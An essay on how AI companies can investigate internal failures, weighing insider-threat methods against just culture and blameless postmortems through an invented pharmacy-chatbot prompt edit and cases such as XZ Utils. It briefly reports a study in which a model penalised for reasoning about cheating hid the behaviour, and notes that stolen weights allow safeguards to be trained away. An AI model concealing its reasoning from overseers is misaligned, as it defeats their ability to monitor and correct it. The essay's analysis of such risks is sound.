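# Insider-Threat Investigation and Just Culture in AI Companies' Incident Handling

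## Two kinds of investigation for the same failure

When an AI system fails because of something that happened inside the company that built it, the company can investigate in two ways. In an insider-threat investigation, it tries to find out whether an insider, meaning anyone with authorised access such as an employee, an intern or a contractor, caused the harm. Investigators work confidentially and preserve evidence so that it can be used for discipline or prosecution. In a safety investigation, the company looks only for causes and ways to prevent a repeat, and assigns no blame. Safety investigations usually go with a just culture, roughly a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing deliberate harm. Both kinds of investigation draw on the same logs and staff.

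In an invented case, a company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions for several pharmacy chains. The bot follows a system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model before a user types anything. At 2:10 one night, someone using an engineer's account adds a sentence telling the bot to always give a definite answer and not mention doubts. The edit goes live without review. By morning, the bot is telling customers they can safely combine medicines that they should not combine. A pharmacist complains at 7:00, and the company restores the old prompt at 9:20. The log shows the account name, the time and the added words.

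That record fits three different explanations. The engineer may have meant to do damage, out of a grudge or for a competitor's money. If it was sabotage, the company should cut off the account, copy the logs and the laptop before anyone can wipe them, and tell few people while the lawyers decide whether to call the police. Or the engineer may have read a week of complaints that the bot hedged too much, wanted to fix it before a morning demonstration, and not stopped to think about medicines. If the change was careless in this way, the company should have a long, unhurried talk with the engineer, then decide whether the carelessness was bad enough to punish. Or the engineer may have done what everybody on the team did every week, because the deployment tool had never required a second approval for prompt edits. The company then has a process gap, a missing check that let an ordinary action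 cause harm, and it needs to change the tool, because firing the engineer would leave the next one free to do the same thing.

The stories overlap because a saboteur would have used the same missing check, so the tool needs fixing whatever the engineer intended. The engineer may also have been asleep at 2:10 while an outsider used the account. Insider threat usually covers that case, as well as intentional or careless harm done through authorised access. In its book on building secure and reliable systems, Google has engineers consider both malice and error by asking whether they could cover their tracks and what their worst well-intentioned mistake could be. It advises limiting the privileges even of people the company trusts. That is sensible engineering before an incident, but afterwards somebody still has to decide how to treat the engineer, and at 9:20 nobody knows which story is true.

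### Security incident response

The practice of treating computer failures as possible attacks gained a dedicated institution in 1988. On 2 November that year, a self-copying program spread from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and within a day hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. According to the FBI's thirty-year retrospective, *The Morris Worm*, a friend of the programmer told *The New York Times* that the program was a harmless experiment and had spread because of a programming error. But the programmer, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris, had broken into the MIT machine to hide where the program came from. The field's founding case therefore involved both a claimed accident and deliberate concealment. A jury found Morris guilty in 1990, the first conviction under a 1986 computer-crime law, and he received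 a fine, probation and community service. In December 1988, the US defence research agency DARPA (1988) announced a Computer Emergency Response Team, based at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The team was to build a network of contacts among technical experts, site managers, government officials and, where appropriate, investigative agencies.

The current American guidance is revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an incident as anything that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. The definition also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law or of security policies and procedures.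 By that definition, the pharmacy edit is an incident whatever the motive, provided the company had a security rule requiring review. But all the opening examples involve an attacker using stolen credentials, ransomware or a phishing email, and much of the advice is suited to dealing with an adversary. The guidance says only authorised personnel should see incident records, partly because the records may identify users who have done something inappropriate. It also says responders should consider possible prosecution when deciding what evidence to keep, and should notify human resources when malicious insider activity has occurred.

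This caution is justified because, unlike investigators of a cracked wing, security investigators may face a saboteur with a company account who might read their messages and then delete a file or prepare an alibi. Nelson and colleagues still ask responders to look for underlying and systemic root causes. They also want teams to share lessons, often as soon as they find them, whereas under the 2012 version teams collected improvements after the incident was over. But they direct those lessons to "appropriate personnel", a narrower audience than a safety investigator would choose.

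### Safety investigation and the blameless postmortem

Aviation has much older rules for investigating without blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, adopted its first standards for accident inquiries in 1951. Under the current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The state that runs the investigation may not release witness statements for other uses unless a designated authority finds that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations. The rule exists because people may stop speaking openly to investigators if their statements are used for other purposes.

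These rules developed over decades. An amendment that ICAO adopted in December 1975 addressed the objective of an investigation and gave certain records privileged status. It also provided for the investigator in charge to inform aviation security authorities when necessary. The present text requires the investigator to do so immediately on suspecting that an act of unlawful interference (aviation's term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage) may have played a part. Aviation therefore protects people who talk to safety investigators and still has those investigators report suspected interference to security authorities.

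In software, this approach became the blameless postmortem, a written review that looks for the causes of a failure in systems and procedures. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), credits healthcare and avionics with the idea. At Google, the writers of a postmortem assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Common triggers include data loss, a service problem that users notice, and an on-call engineer having to roll back a release, so the pharmacy bot's failure would probably have led to one. Teams then share the postmortem with the widest audience that could learn from it. In one example from the chapter, an engineer's release took down a critical service for four minutes despite thorough testing. The engineer rolled it back at once, described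 the episode at a company-wide meeting in 2014, and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause.

John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for working this way in a 2012 post, *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a copy of which is on his blog, Kitchen Soap. His central point is that to understand a failure, a company needs the engineer's detailed account of what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they assumed. An engineer who expects a reprimand leaves these details out. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, weak spots stay hidden, errors become more likely, and managers punish someone again after the next one.

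Etsy (2016) later published a guide to running the meetings, with an example based on real notes. An engineer had caused a nine-minute outage and blamed it entirely on inattention. The group was ready to write "engineer error" and get back to work, but the person leading the meeting asked the engineer to go through the morning step by step. Two colleagues had reviewed and approved the change. The engineer had then waited for the automatic tests and checked the results page, where the number of failures looked like zero but was eight. The page used a small italic font with slashed zeros, and most people in the room, including the leader, had misread the number in the same way.

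An investigator looking for a culprit would have gotten a confession within a minute but probably would not have learned about the font. This is only one example, and Etsy chose it. Google credits its postmortems with fewer outages, but the chapter gives no figures. Advocates of blameless review do not extend it to everything. O'Reilly's *Embracing the Human Elements*, a chapter from a book on post-incident reviews, holds in the same passage that human error should never count as a cause and that companies must not tolerate gross negligence or harmful acts.

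### Where they collide

For the first hour or so a company can run both kinds of response from the same desk. Google does: according to O'Reilly's *Crisis Management*, a chapter of the company's book on secure and reliable systems, it handles security incidents with the same incident-management framework it uses for outages. Either way somebody has to take charge and get the old prompt back. The trouble starts once investigators want to talk to people. In pure form the two approaches would handle the pharmacy bot like this:

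| | Security incident response | Safety investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the harm, find out who or what caused it, and keep proof for discipline or a court | Find out how the edit reached customers and prevent a repeat |
| Assumption about staff | Anyone with access might have meant it | Everyone meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew |
| Who learns of it | People whose task requires it | Everyone who could learn from it |
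| When people give their account | Usually after investigators have secured logs and devices, with a suspect often last | Early, while memories are fresh, and often in a group |
| What happens to their statements | They become evidence and can support dismissal or prosecution | They feed the findings, and nobody uses them to punish the speaker |

Most companies mix the two columns. This does the least harm in the purpose row, since a company can want both proof and prevention. Mixing is harder in the rows on interviews and statements. Suppose the company holds a postmortem that same afternoon and shows the full timeline to the engineer and twelve colleagues. This is the best way to learn what happened if the edit was a mistake. But if it was sabotage, the company has just shown the saboteur what it knows and what it has missed. It has also supplied an innocent explanation, because people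 in a postmortem assume there is one. The company may also have promised not to use what people say in the meeting against them. If it broke that promise after learning the truth, employees would stop believing later ones.

Suppose the company instead starts with an insider-threat investigation. Security staff disable the engineer's account, take the laptop and tell the team nothing. These are the right moves against a saboteur. But an engineer who was merely hasty will reasonably find a lawyer and answer only what the lawyer allows. The rest of the team will notice that a colleague has vanished after a prompt edit, and those who have made similar edits at night (all of them, if a process gap explains the failure) will have a reason to keep quiet about it. The company may never learn that skipping review was normal, which is the fact it most needs.

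Aviation at least has a rule for when a safety investigator begins to suspect a crime, but Google's chapter on postmortems describes no comparable step. Its method assumes that people acted in good faith, so a software company that adopts it has to work out for itself what to do when that assumption is in doubt.

### What is different at an AI company

All this applies to any company with computers and employees, but several features of AI companies make it worse, including the system prompt. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the system prompt as an input from the developer that by default accompanies every use of an agent through the developer's own interface. An edit to a popular product's prompt can therefore change how the model behaves towards millions of people at once. The prompt is also written in plain language. A typing error in ordinary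 program code will often stop the program or fail an automatic test, as happened eight times at Etsy, but a prompt with a bad sentence still runs. It is also hard to infer the motive from the sentence, since an instruction to sound definite could come from a saboteur or from a product manager tired of complaints.

Theft is a more pressing worry at an AI company than at most software firms. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training has adjusted until the model performs well. They hold nearly everything the company paid for in training. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model without the company's permission, and can try to train its safeguards away. The company therefore has grounds to limit what its staff can see and to monitor how they use their access, even when nothing has gone wrong. The risk of theft also affects any safety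 inquiry that follows a failure, because a frank account of how a prompt edit gets past review, which the safety team wants to circulate, would also be useful to a thief.

Many people can affect what a model does. Some choose training data or decide which answers to reward, and others write the software that handles the model's inputs and connects it to tools. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own in software or elsewhere, increasingly do some of this work, often using a staff member's permissions. If an agent made the 2:10 edit while the engineer slept, the engineer may be able to say little more than what the task was. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of the agent's activity, including its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they act, and give them to investigators on request. Such logs can help a good deal, but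 they are not testimony. The same paper cites an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about how to cheat could lead it to hide the behaviour.

Finally, the cause may be unclear even to the people who built the system. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into system factors (training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the surrounding software), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent takes in information, decides and acts). Several can combine in one incident, and scientific understanding of how some system factors produce bad behaviour is still, in their word, "preliminary". In the pharmacy case, the edit seems the likely cause, but the drug database that the bot consults might have failed that same night, or the company might have switched to a new version of the model. Staff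 can test whether the edit was responsible by asking the bot the same questions with and without the sentence, while holding the model version and the database fixed. They need to repeat each question many times because a model can answer it differently each time. Without this test, a security team may spend a week investigating an engineer whose edit had no effect, and a safety team may add a review step for prompts while the database goes on failing.

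## What just culture protects and what it does not

Suppose those tests confirm that the 2:10 edit caused the pharmacy bot's dangerous answers. The company can add a review step, but it still has to decide how to treat the engineer, and its choice will affect how much the next engineer is willing to tell the company. Just culture is a policy for making that decision.

The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in hazardous industries, described just culture in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) as an atmosphere of trust in which an organisation encourages people to give it safety information, or even rewards them for it. People must also know where the organisation draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Reason rejected a "no-blame" culture as neither feasible nor desirable, because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage, drug abuse and reckless rule-breaking,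 deserve sanctions, and the workforce would not find a blanket amnesty credible. Reason (2000) added that people must share an understanding of where the line lies, which rules out a line that managers work out privately after each incident.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) put just culture into law for the reporting of safety events in civil aviation. Under its definition of just culture, people are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". A later article removes the protection in two situations. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure to take care that was evidently needed, that leads to either foreseeable damage or a serious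 threat to aviation safety. An airline that wants to discipline a pilot based on the pilot's own report therefore has a heavy burden of proof. But the rule on employers covers how they use information from a report, so it would help the pharmacy engineer less, because the company already has the account name and the edit from its log.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American hospitals, sorts behaviour by the choice a person made. In a PSNet interview, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut the person believes is fine, as when a nurse skips the second identity check because the patient is familiar. Reckless behaviour is choosing to put others in harm's way, and Marx's example is drunk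 driving. Managers should coach people out of at-risk behaviour and punish recklessness. An engineer who pasted the new sentence into the wrong bot's prompt would have made a human error. An engineer who added it to make the bot firmer, without thinking about medicines, would have engaged in at-risk behaviour. An engineer who knew that customers asked this bot about drug combinations, saw the danger, and made the change anyway because the demonstration mattered more would have been reckless.

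These three categories cover only staff who meant no harm, so a company that adopts them alone has no category for an engineer who wanted customers to come to harm. Another version of Marx's scheme, in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), a primer for hospital executives, has four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. By 2019, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), Marx had added two categories to the familiar three, knowingly causing harm (sometimes justified) and purposely causing harm (never justified).

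Just culture also differs from the blameless postmortem that Google and Etsy use. Participants in a postmortem are not there to judge anyone, so they draw no line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, but a discipline policy needs one. A company can have both if it handles discipline outside the postmortem. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Reason called the no-blame movement of the 1990s an improvement on the punitive cultures before it. But he said its supporters had not confronted people who wilfully and often repeatedly did dangerous things, or properly dealt with how to distinguish culpable acts from innocent ones.

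### Reason's decision tree

Reason's own answer to that problem was a decision tree. A manager or a panel takes one unsafe act at a time, since an accident usually involves several, and works through these questions:

1. Did the person intend the action and also its consequences? If so, the act counts as sabotage or other malevolent damage, and is probably a criminal matter beyond what the organisation can handle internally.
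2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? A medical reason makes this less blameworthy, though still wrong.
3. Was the person knowingly violating safe operating procedures? If so, the panel checks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking good procedures may be reckless. If the procedures were bad, the system induced the violation.
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If not, the panel looks for gaps in training, selection or experience. Where it finds them, the system induced the error. Otherwise the person may have been negligent.
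5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests retraining, or perhaps a different job.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The panel asks whether someone with similar qualifications and experience, in the same position and seeing events as they looked at the time, would probably have behaved differently. Reason suggests also asking real colleagues whether they could be sure of not doing the same thing. Failing the test does not by itself show that the person is to blame. A technician's bad wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster, and Reason thinks the technician would have failed the test, because a properly trained colleague would have done the job differently. But the technician was hardworking and largely self-taught, and the inquiry traced the underlying fault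 to poor training and supervision, so Reason counts the error as system-induced.

Reason treats malevolent damage and recreational drug or alcohol use as clearly blameworthy. A grey area, which includes possible recklessness and possible negligence, requires careful judgement. Reason treats the remaining categories as blameless unless there are aggravating factors, and estimates from experience, not from a study, that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts would fall into this blameless group.

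In the case of the pharmacy edit, the panel can't get past the first question without knowing what the engineer intended. The engineer, if it was the engineer, certainly meant to add the sentence. A security team is still trying to find out whether the engineer also meant customers to get bad advice, and Reason gives no method for settling that. The gap matters less in aviation, where a pilot who errs is usually on board. Reason describes a co-pilot who misheard an altitude on the way into Nairobi in 1975, so that the crew came out of cloud a little more than 200 feet above the ground. Investigators could rule out a deliberate crash without a long inquiry because the co-pilot was in danger too, but they can't make the same inference about a prompt engineer who works from home and shares none of the customers' danger.

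If the panel assumes good intent and carries on, it can clear a saboteur, which is worse than a delay. The engineer broke no rule, because none required a second approval. Colleagues made unreviewed edits every week, so the engineer passes the substitution test, and with a clean history the edit is classed as a blameless error. A saboteur who chose the same edit would get the same result, because the test compares what people did and a careful saboteur does what everyone else does. The panel also has to know who made the edit, because if an outsider was using the account, it is judging the wrong person. Later versions of Reason's tree keep this structure, and Traficom's *Decision making chart*, which the Finnish transport regulator derived from the tree, also includes the question of whether the person intended the consequences.

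The method works better for carelessness, especially with a check that Reason added later, which the Global Aviation Information Network calls the foresight test. The panel asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely, such as working a double shift. Rewriting a medical bot's instructions at 2:10 might well count. Even then, the panel applies the substitution test, since the whole team may have been working those hours because its managers had scheduled the demonstration for the morning.

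### The argument for protecting people who speak

The argument for restraint in punishing people has four premises. The people involved in a failure know much about its causes that nobody else knows. Fear of punishment makes them withhold that information. An organisation cannot fix problems it does not hear about. And it gains more by hearing about mistakes than it loses by giving up punishment as a deterrent.

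Investigators now depend less on confession to learn what people did. In the 1990s British Airways already scanned each flight's recorder for unsafe events without waiting for a pilot to report one, and the pharmacy company's log records the exact words of the edit. Motives and assumptions are harder to recover. Reason recounts that from 1992 British Airways also invited pilots who had filed a safety report to answer a confidential questionnaire, because the reports were good on technical and procedural matters but the airline wanted a channel more sensitive to human factors. It received 550 usable answers in the first year. The pharmacy log cannot show how the engineer thought "definite" would affect a question about medicines, and nobody at Etsy would have learned about the misleading zeros from the outage data.

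Evidence that fear keeps people quiet is plentiful but mostly indirect. In the late 1990s the Harvard professor Lucian Leape told a congressional committee that hospital reporting systems caught only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. Marx cites this testimony and uses a scenario to show how fear could keep the figure so low. A hospital worker who takes blood samples switches off a patient's bright lights and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, despite a strict rule to label them at the bedside. The worker mislabels one tube, and the patient reacts badly to the transfusion. Marx asks whether the worker would admit breaking the rule if doing so could lead to discipline, or would claim to have followed procedure and not to know how the mix-up happened.

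The best-known study, Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), compared eight hospital units and found higher detected drug error rates where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Edmondson had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. She argued that detected error rates depend both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may be the greater influence where errors have serious consequences. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) illustrates how large the gap can be with a unit that reports ten times as many errors as another. Management styles also varied widely, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. In a punitive unit, one nurse who had made a mistake felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad", whereas managers in the more open units discussed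 their own mistakes with staff.

The study covered only eight units and did not randomly assign managers to them. It also leaves a lasting problem with using reported errors to measure safety, because reports may fall either when safety improves or when people stop speaking up. Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* later used reported medication errors to look for the benefits of safer working habits in nursing units.

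Reporting rose much more in Denmark. A law that came into force in August 2001 required aviation staff to report safety events, required the authorities to keep the reports confidential, and barred anyone from prosecuting a reporter on the basis of them. Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year after, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. Reports that aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Apparently all 15 of the earlier reports were of this kind, so most of the increase came from other kinds of events, which controllers had not been reporting at all. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), and the authorities received 3,617 reports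 of all kinds in 2002.

These figures cannot show that freedom from punishment made the difference, because Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time and penalized anyone who failed to report. The air traffic service also ran a briefing campaign, set up a department to investigate reports, and told the people who filed them what had resulted. The controllers' association had complained on national television about obstacles to reporting, so protection probably mattered, but how much is unknown.

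*The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting*, a newer comparison with a similar problem, surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe and compared their answers with an earlier survey in Australia, where the law did not define just culture. In Europe, 84 per cent trusted their airline's just culture, against 57 per cent in Australia. Even with the legal definition and high trust, a third of the European pilots admitted that they had failed to report something or had reported it incompletely, compared with 53 per cent of the Australians. Supporters would predict a difference in this direction, but the researchers say it is unknown whether the law has anything to do with it.

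Fear is also only one reason people stay silent. In *Drawing the Line*, Hudson lists fear of prosecution alongside reluctance to look unprofessional or to bring people in authority unwelcome news. The extra work and doubt that anyone will act also put people off. Pierobon (2026) focuses on that doubt in *Trusting the Process*, arguing that voluntary reporting works only if people believe a report will get a meaningful response. A promise not to punish would do little for an engineer who has complained twice about the missing review step and heard nothing.

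The premise that an organisation cannot fix what it does not hear about is only partly true. The pharmacy company can require a second approval for prompt edits without hearing from the engineer. The premise holds better for hazards that have not yet caused an accident. Danish analysts found many cases of potential runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles on a runway where they should not be) in the new reports, and the authorities acted on them. But hearing about a hazard does not guarantee that it will be fixed. Reason describes a Swedish workplace study in which a new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from staff, but accidents did not fall significantly. After researchers trained staff to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, but accidents were just as frequent. Results at British Airways looked better. Its safety reports more than trebled between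 1990 and 1995, while the number in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. However, the airline assigned those categories itself, and there was no comparison group.

The loss of deterrence is the hardest part of the argument to test. The Global Aviation Information Network quotes both sides. The American Law Institute, in drafting its model criminal code, held that people who know they may be punished for inadvertently creating a risk have an additional motive to take care. The legal scholars Robinson and Grall replied that a negligent person is unaware of the risk and so arguably cannot be deterred. Both points apply to the pharmacy engineer, who had not thought about medicines but might have waited until morning after seeing a colleague lose a job over an unreviewed edit. That dismissal might also have taught the engineer to keep quiet.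 Reason, summarising the psychology, says that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment, and punishment after a proper investigation is nearly always delayed. None of these studies measured how much care an organisation loses when it stops punishing mistakes. The loss is probably small if Reason is right that nine in ten unsafe acts are blameless, but no study supports that figure.

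All of this evidence comes from aviation, hospitals and ordinary workplaces. Security mistakes, such as typing a password into a fake login page, may call for even more protection, because a security team that hears within minutes can lock the account before the attacker uses it. But it would be unwise to use the Danish numbers to estimate what an AI company would gain, because the controllers reported to an authority that had no reason to suspect them of working for somebody else.

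### Who draws the line

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that someone with authority decides where the line falls between an honest mistake and a culpable one, usually afterwards, rather than an investigator discovering it. The important question is therefore who decides. The same edit can look like initiative to a product manager and like gross negligence to a lawyer facing claims from injured customers. Judging afterwards makes this worse because, as Braun (2026) explains in *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure*, people who know the outcome can easily pick out the one piece of data that mattered and build a neat story in which someone should have noticed it. Rank also affects these judgments. When Marx's firm asked hospital staff about a doctor and a nurse who had both failed to clean their hands, it found radically different views of what each should answer for.

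Defenders of just culture point to procedural safeguards. James Reason would have a "jury" of the person's peers judge the conduct. The European Union's regulation requires each aviation organisation to consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules before it applies just culture, and each country to name a body to which employees can complain if they think an employer has broken the protections. These arrangements let staff know roughly where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is before anything goes wrong, and they ensure that the manager who needs someone to blame is not the only judge, though they don't make the line objective. An AI company could easily copy the consultation, but a peer jury is harder to arrange when the security team wants as few colleagues as possible to know about the case.

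Dekker and others prefer a restorative just culture, in which people ask who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it. Everyone affected takes part in the conversation, including the person who made the mistake. *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* places Dekker among researchers who argue that punishment makes it harder for an organisation to learn. *Restorative Just Culture* classes culpability algorithms in general as retributive, and warns that going through one, or "being just cultured", can harm staff and the organisation.

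The usual example is Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in north-west England. *The last resort*, which discusses similar reforms at a Welsh health board, reports that after Mersey Care adopted the restorative approach it had fewer suspensions and dismissals, more reports of adverse events, less staff absence and better retention. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The fall in suspensions and dismissals mainly confirms that managers carried out the decision to suspend fewer people. The increase in reports could mean more honesty or more errors, as Edmondson's study showed. Absence and retention are more informative, but comparing one trust before and after the change cannot rule out other causes. *Humanizing harm*, which favours restorative methods, describes as "tentative" the evidence that people harmed by healthcare find it validating to choose how and to whom they tell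 their story.

The Welsh reformers also excluded intentional, malicious and criminal acts, which they thought fully merited a formal investigation. So the restorative approach still requires somebody to decide that an incident was not malicious before inviting the people involved to sit down together, and nobody can yet make that decision in the pharmacy case.

### Whether protection excuses carelessness

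Critics also charge that people who expect no punishment will take less care, but in one respect just culture is stricter than what most organisations already do. Marx wants managers to judge the risk a person chose to take and ignore the outcome, so a reckless act that harms nobody gets the same response as one that kills. In the most blameworthy of the scenarios in the 2001 primer, a blood-bank technologist who dislikes the supervisor skips a required second check and forges a colleague's initials. The patient gets the right blood and is fine. A hospital that punished by outcome might ignore the forgery but discipline the worker who had switched off the lights to comfort a patient.

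The charge is harder to answer when everybody is careless. In the PSNet interview, Marx says doctors follow hand-cleaning rules on ward rounds close to 50 per cent of the time. Hospitals tolerate this, so a doctor who doesn't clean their hands is following a local norm, although the behaviour looks reckless to an outsider. Patient Safety Solutions uses a test similar to the substitution test: if others in the organisation would probably have made the same choice, the behaviour was most likely at-risk and not reckless. Under that rule, a bad habit becomes excusable once enough people have it, so the rule would protect every member of the pharmacy team for their unreviewed edits.

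Marx replies that an organisation can declare a practice reckless if it then acts on every breach, including harmless ones, because staff will otherwise not take the declaration seriously. Hudson's version of Reason's tree, which the Global Aviation Information Network reproduces, handles routine violations by coaching everyone who condoned them, at all levels. This seems right for the pharmacy company. Dismissing one engineer for what the whole team did would be unfair and would teach the others to hide it, but the managers who let the habit grow should not escape attention just because the test cleared the engineer. If the company announces that changing a live prompt now requires a second approval, and builds that requirement into the tool, an engineer who then bypasses it has a much weaker claim to protection.

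### When someone may be lying

The most serious difficulty for an AI company is that someone may be faking good intent. This happened to XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements in 2021. Other accounts, probably working with Jia Tan, complained about the slow pace and pressed the overstretched volunteer who maintained the project to accept help. Jia Tan gained the right to publish new versions, and early in 2024 released one with a backdoor that could have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines. In March, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, investigated, and found the backdoor before most systems had installed that version. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

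Before anyone discovered the backdoor, it caused memory errors in the new release, which a checking tool reported. People preparing the release for Fedora, a version of Linux, worked with Jia Tan to get rid of the errors, which made the backdoor harder to notice. They were doing what a blameless reviewer would recommend, asking the person who knew the code best for a full account and assuming it was honest.

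Just culture does not protect Jia Tan. Every definition in this section excludes deliberate harm, and the Danish law withheld immunity from anyone whose report involved deliberate sabotage. A blameless review would still have helped with part of the problem, because the published package contained code that was not in the project's public source repository, and volunteers can fix that mismatch without knowing who exploited it. The exclusion applies only once somebody knows the harm was deliberate. Until then, Jia Tan looks like a helpful colleague who made a mistake, and anyone who suspects every such colleague of sabotage will lose the cooperation that just culture is meant to secure.

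A company could promise not to use what an engineer says as grounds for punishment unless it finds that the engineer meant to cause harm. A saboteur would gain only time from such a promise. Its value to an honest engineer depends on how well the company can tell honest engineers from saboteurs, and someone whose innocent edit looks exactly like sabotage may sensibly say nothing until the security team reaches a conclusion.

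## How an insider-threat investigation works and why it restricts information

The way the security team works affects how long an honest engineer waits for that conclusion and what colleagues hear in the meantime. Security investigators also classify staff differently than a just-culture panel does.

### Malicious, negligent and compromised insiders

The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has studied insider cases since 2001. It defines a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access to an organisation's network, systems or data, and who intentionally exceeded or used that access in a way that harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information. An unintentional insider has the same kind of access but no malicious intent, and causes harm, or substantially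 raises the chance of serious harm later, through action or inaction.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguishes negligent insiders from accidental ones in its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020). Negligent insiders know the security rules but ignore them, for example by holding a secure door open for a stranger or putting off an update. Accidental insiders make a mistake, such as mistyping an email address. A compromised insider is someone whose account or device an outsider has taken over, often after a phishing email. In a 2013 study, CERT researchers counted such cases as unintentional because the insider's slip had let the outsider in.

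In the pharmacy case, the engineer with a grudge would be classed as malicious, the sleeping engineer as compromised, and the one who hurried to fix the bot before a demonstration as negligent or accidental, depending on the rules. But an engineer who did only what the whole team did every week would also fit CERT's definition of an unintentional insider. Because these categories describe people, the file records a gap in the process as a type of insider.

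The word "negligent" is also a problem because CISA's description of a negligent insider fits Marx's example of a nurse who skips the second identity check, and managers should coach that nurse. A company that copies "negligent insider" from a security report into a personnel file may therefore punish someone its own just-culture policy protects.

### From the first alert to the interview

An investigation begins with an automatic alert, a tip from a colleague or, as at the pharmacy company, a complaint from outside. Security teams act on weak signals because waiting for certainty gives a thief time to finish, but most weak signals are false. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of them malicious, and its software flags 90 per cent of malicious people and only 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag four or five malicious insiders and about 50 innocent people, so roughly one alert in twelve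 is right. Acting on tips can also discourage reporting, because some staff will stop mentioning a colleague's odd edits if they learn that doing so can start a secret inquiry into that colleague.

Investigators next preserve the evidence in secret, because the subject could still destroy it. A standard guide from 2002, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* by Brezinski and Killalea, recommends starting with whatever will vanish first, such as the contents of a running computer's memory, and working towards disks and backups. Investigators also stop the automatic deletion of old logs. For each copy they compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and they record who has handled it. Secrecy can conflict with stopping the harm, since cutting off an account alerts its owner. With customers at risk, the pharmacy company should cut off the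 account anyway.

A safety investigator would want the same copies of the logs as an insider-threat investigator. Copying them does not make the team less candid at first, but the team becomes more guarded when it discovers that investigators have read its messages. Engineers who joked in a group chat about skipping review may move such talk to their own phones, where neither investigator will see it.

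The third step is to limit who knows about the case. A typical group has a security investigator, a lawyer, someone from the personnel department and perhaps one engineer who understands the system. The lawyer advises on employment law and evidence, and on whether legal privilege can keep the findings out of court. Under the need-to-know rule, nobody else is told. A larger group might include an accomplice or a friend who warns the subject, and witnesses who talk to each other can unintentionally make their accounts match. The rule also protects the subject, who may be innocent. If eleven alerts in twelve are false, investigating openly would put eleven innocent people under public suspicion for every guilty one.

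But the people who know the innocent explanation are often outside the group. Any of the pharmacy engineer's teammates could quickly explain that nobody gets approval for prompt edits. An investigator from another department who isn't allowed to ask them may take the missing approval as evidence of concealment.

A review of access records can partly make up for this. Investigators compare door badges, logins, downloads and code changes with what the subject normally does. They should also check whether the subject was responsible for the activity, including whether the 2:10 session came from the engineer's usual laptop and network and whether an AI agent was running under the engineer's permissions. Investigators review records before holding interviews because coaching can't change what was recorded. The most useful query for a safety investigator counts how many other people pushed unreviewed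 prompt edits in the past three months, though a security team may not think to run it. If nearly everyone did, the company has found its process gap without an interview. Records still show only actions and times, and a tired engineer's late-night work, viewed in isolation, can look like an attempt to avoid notice.

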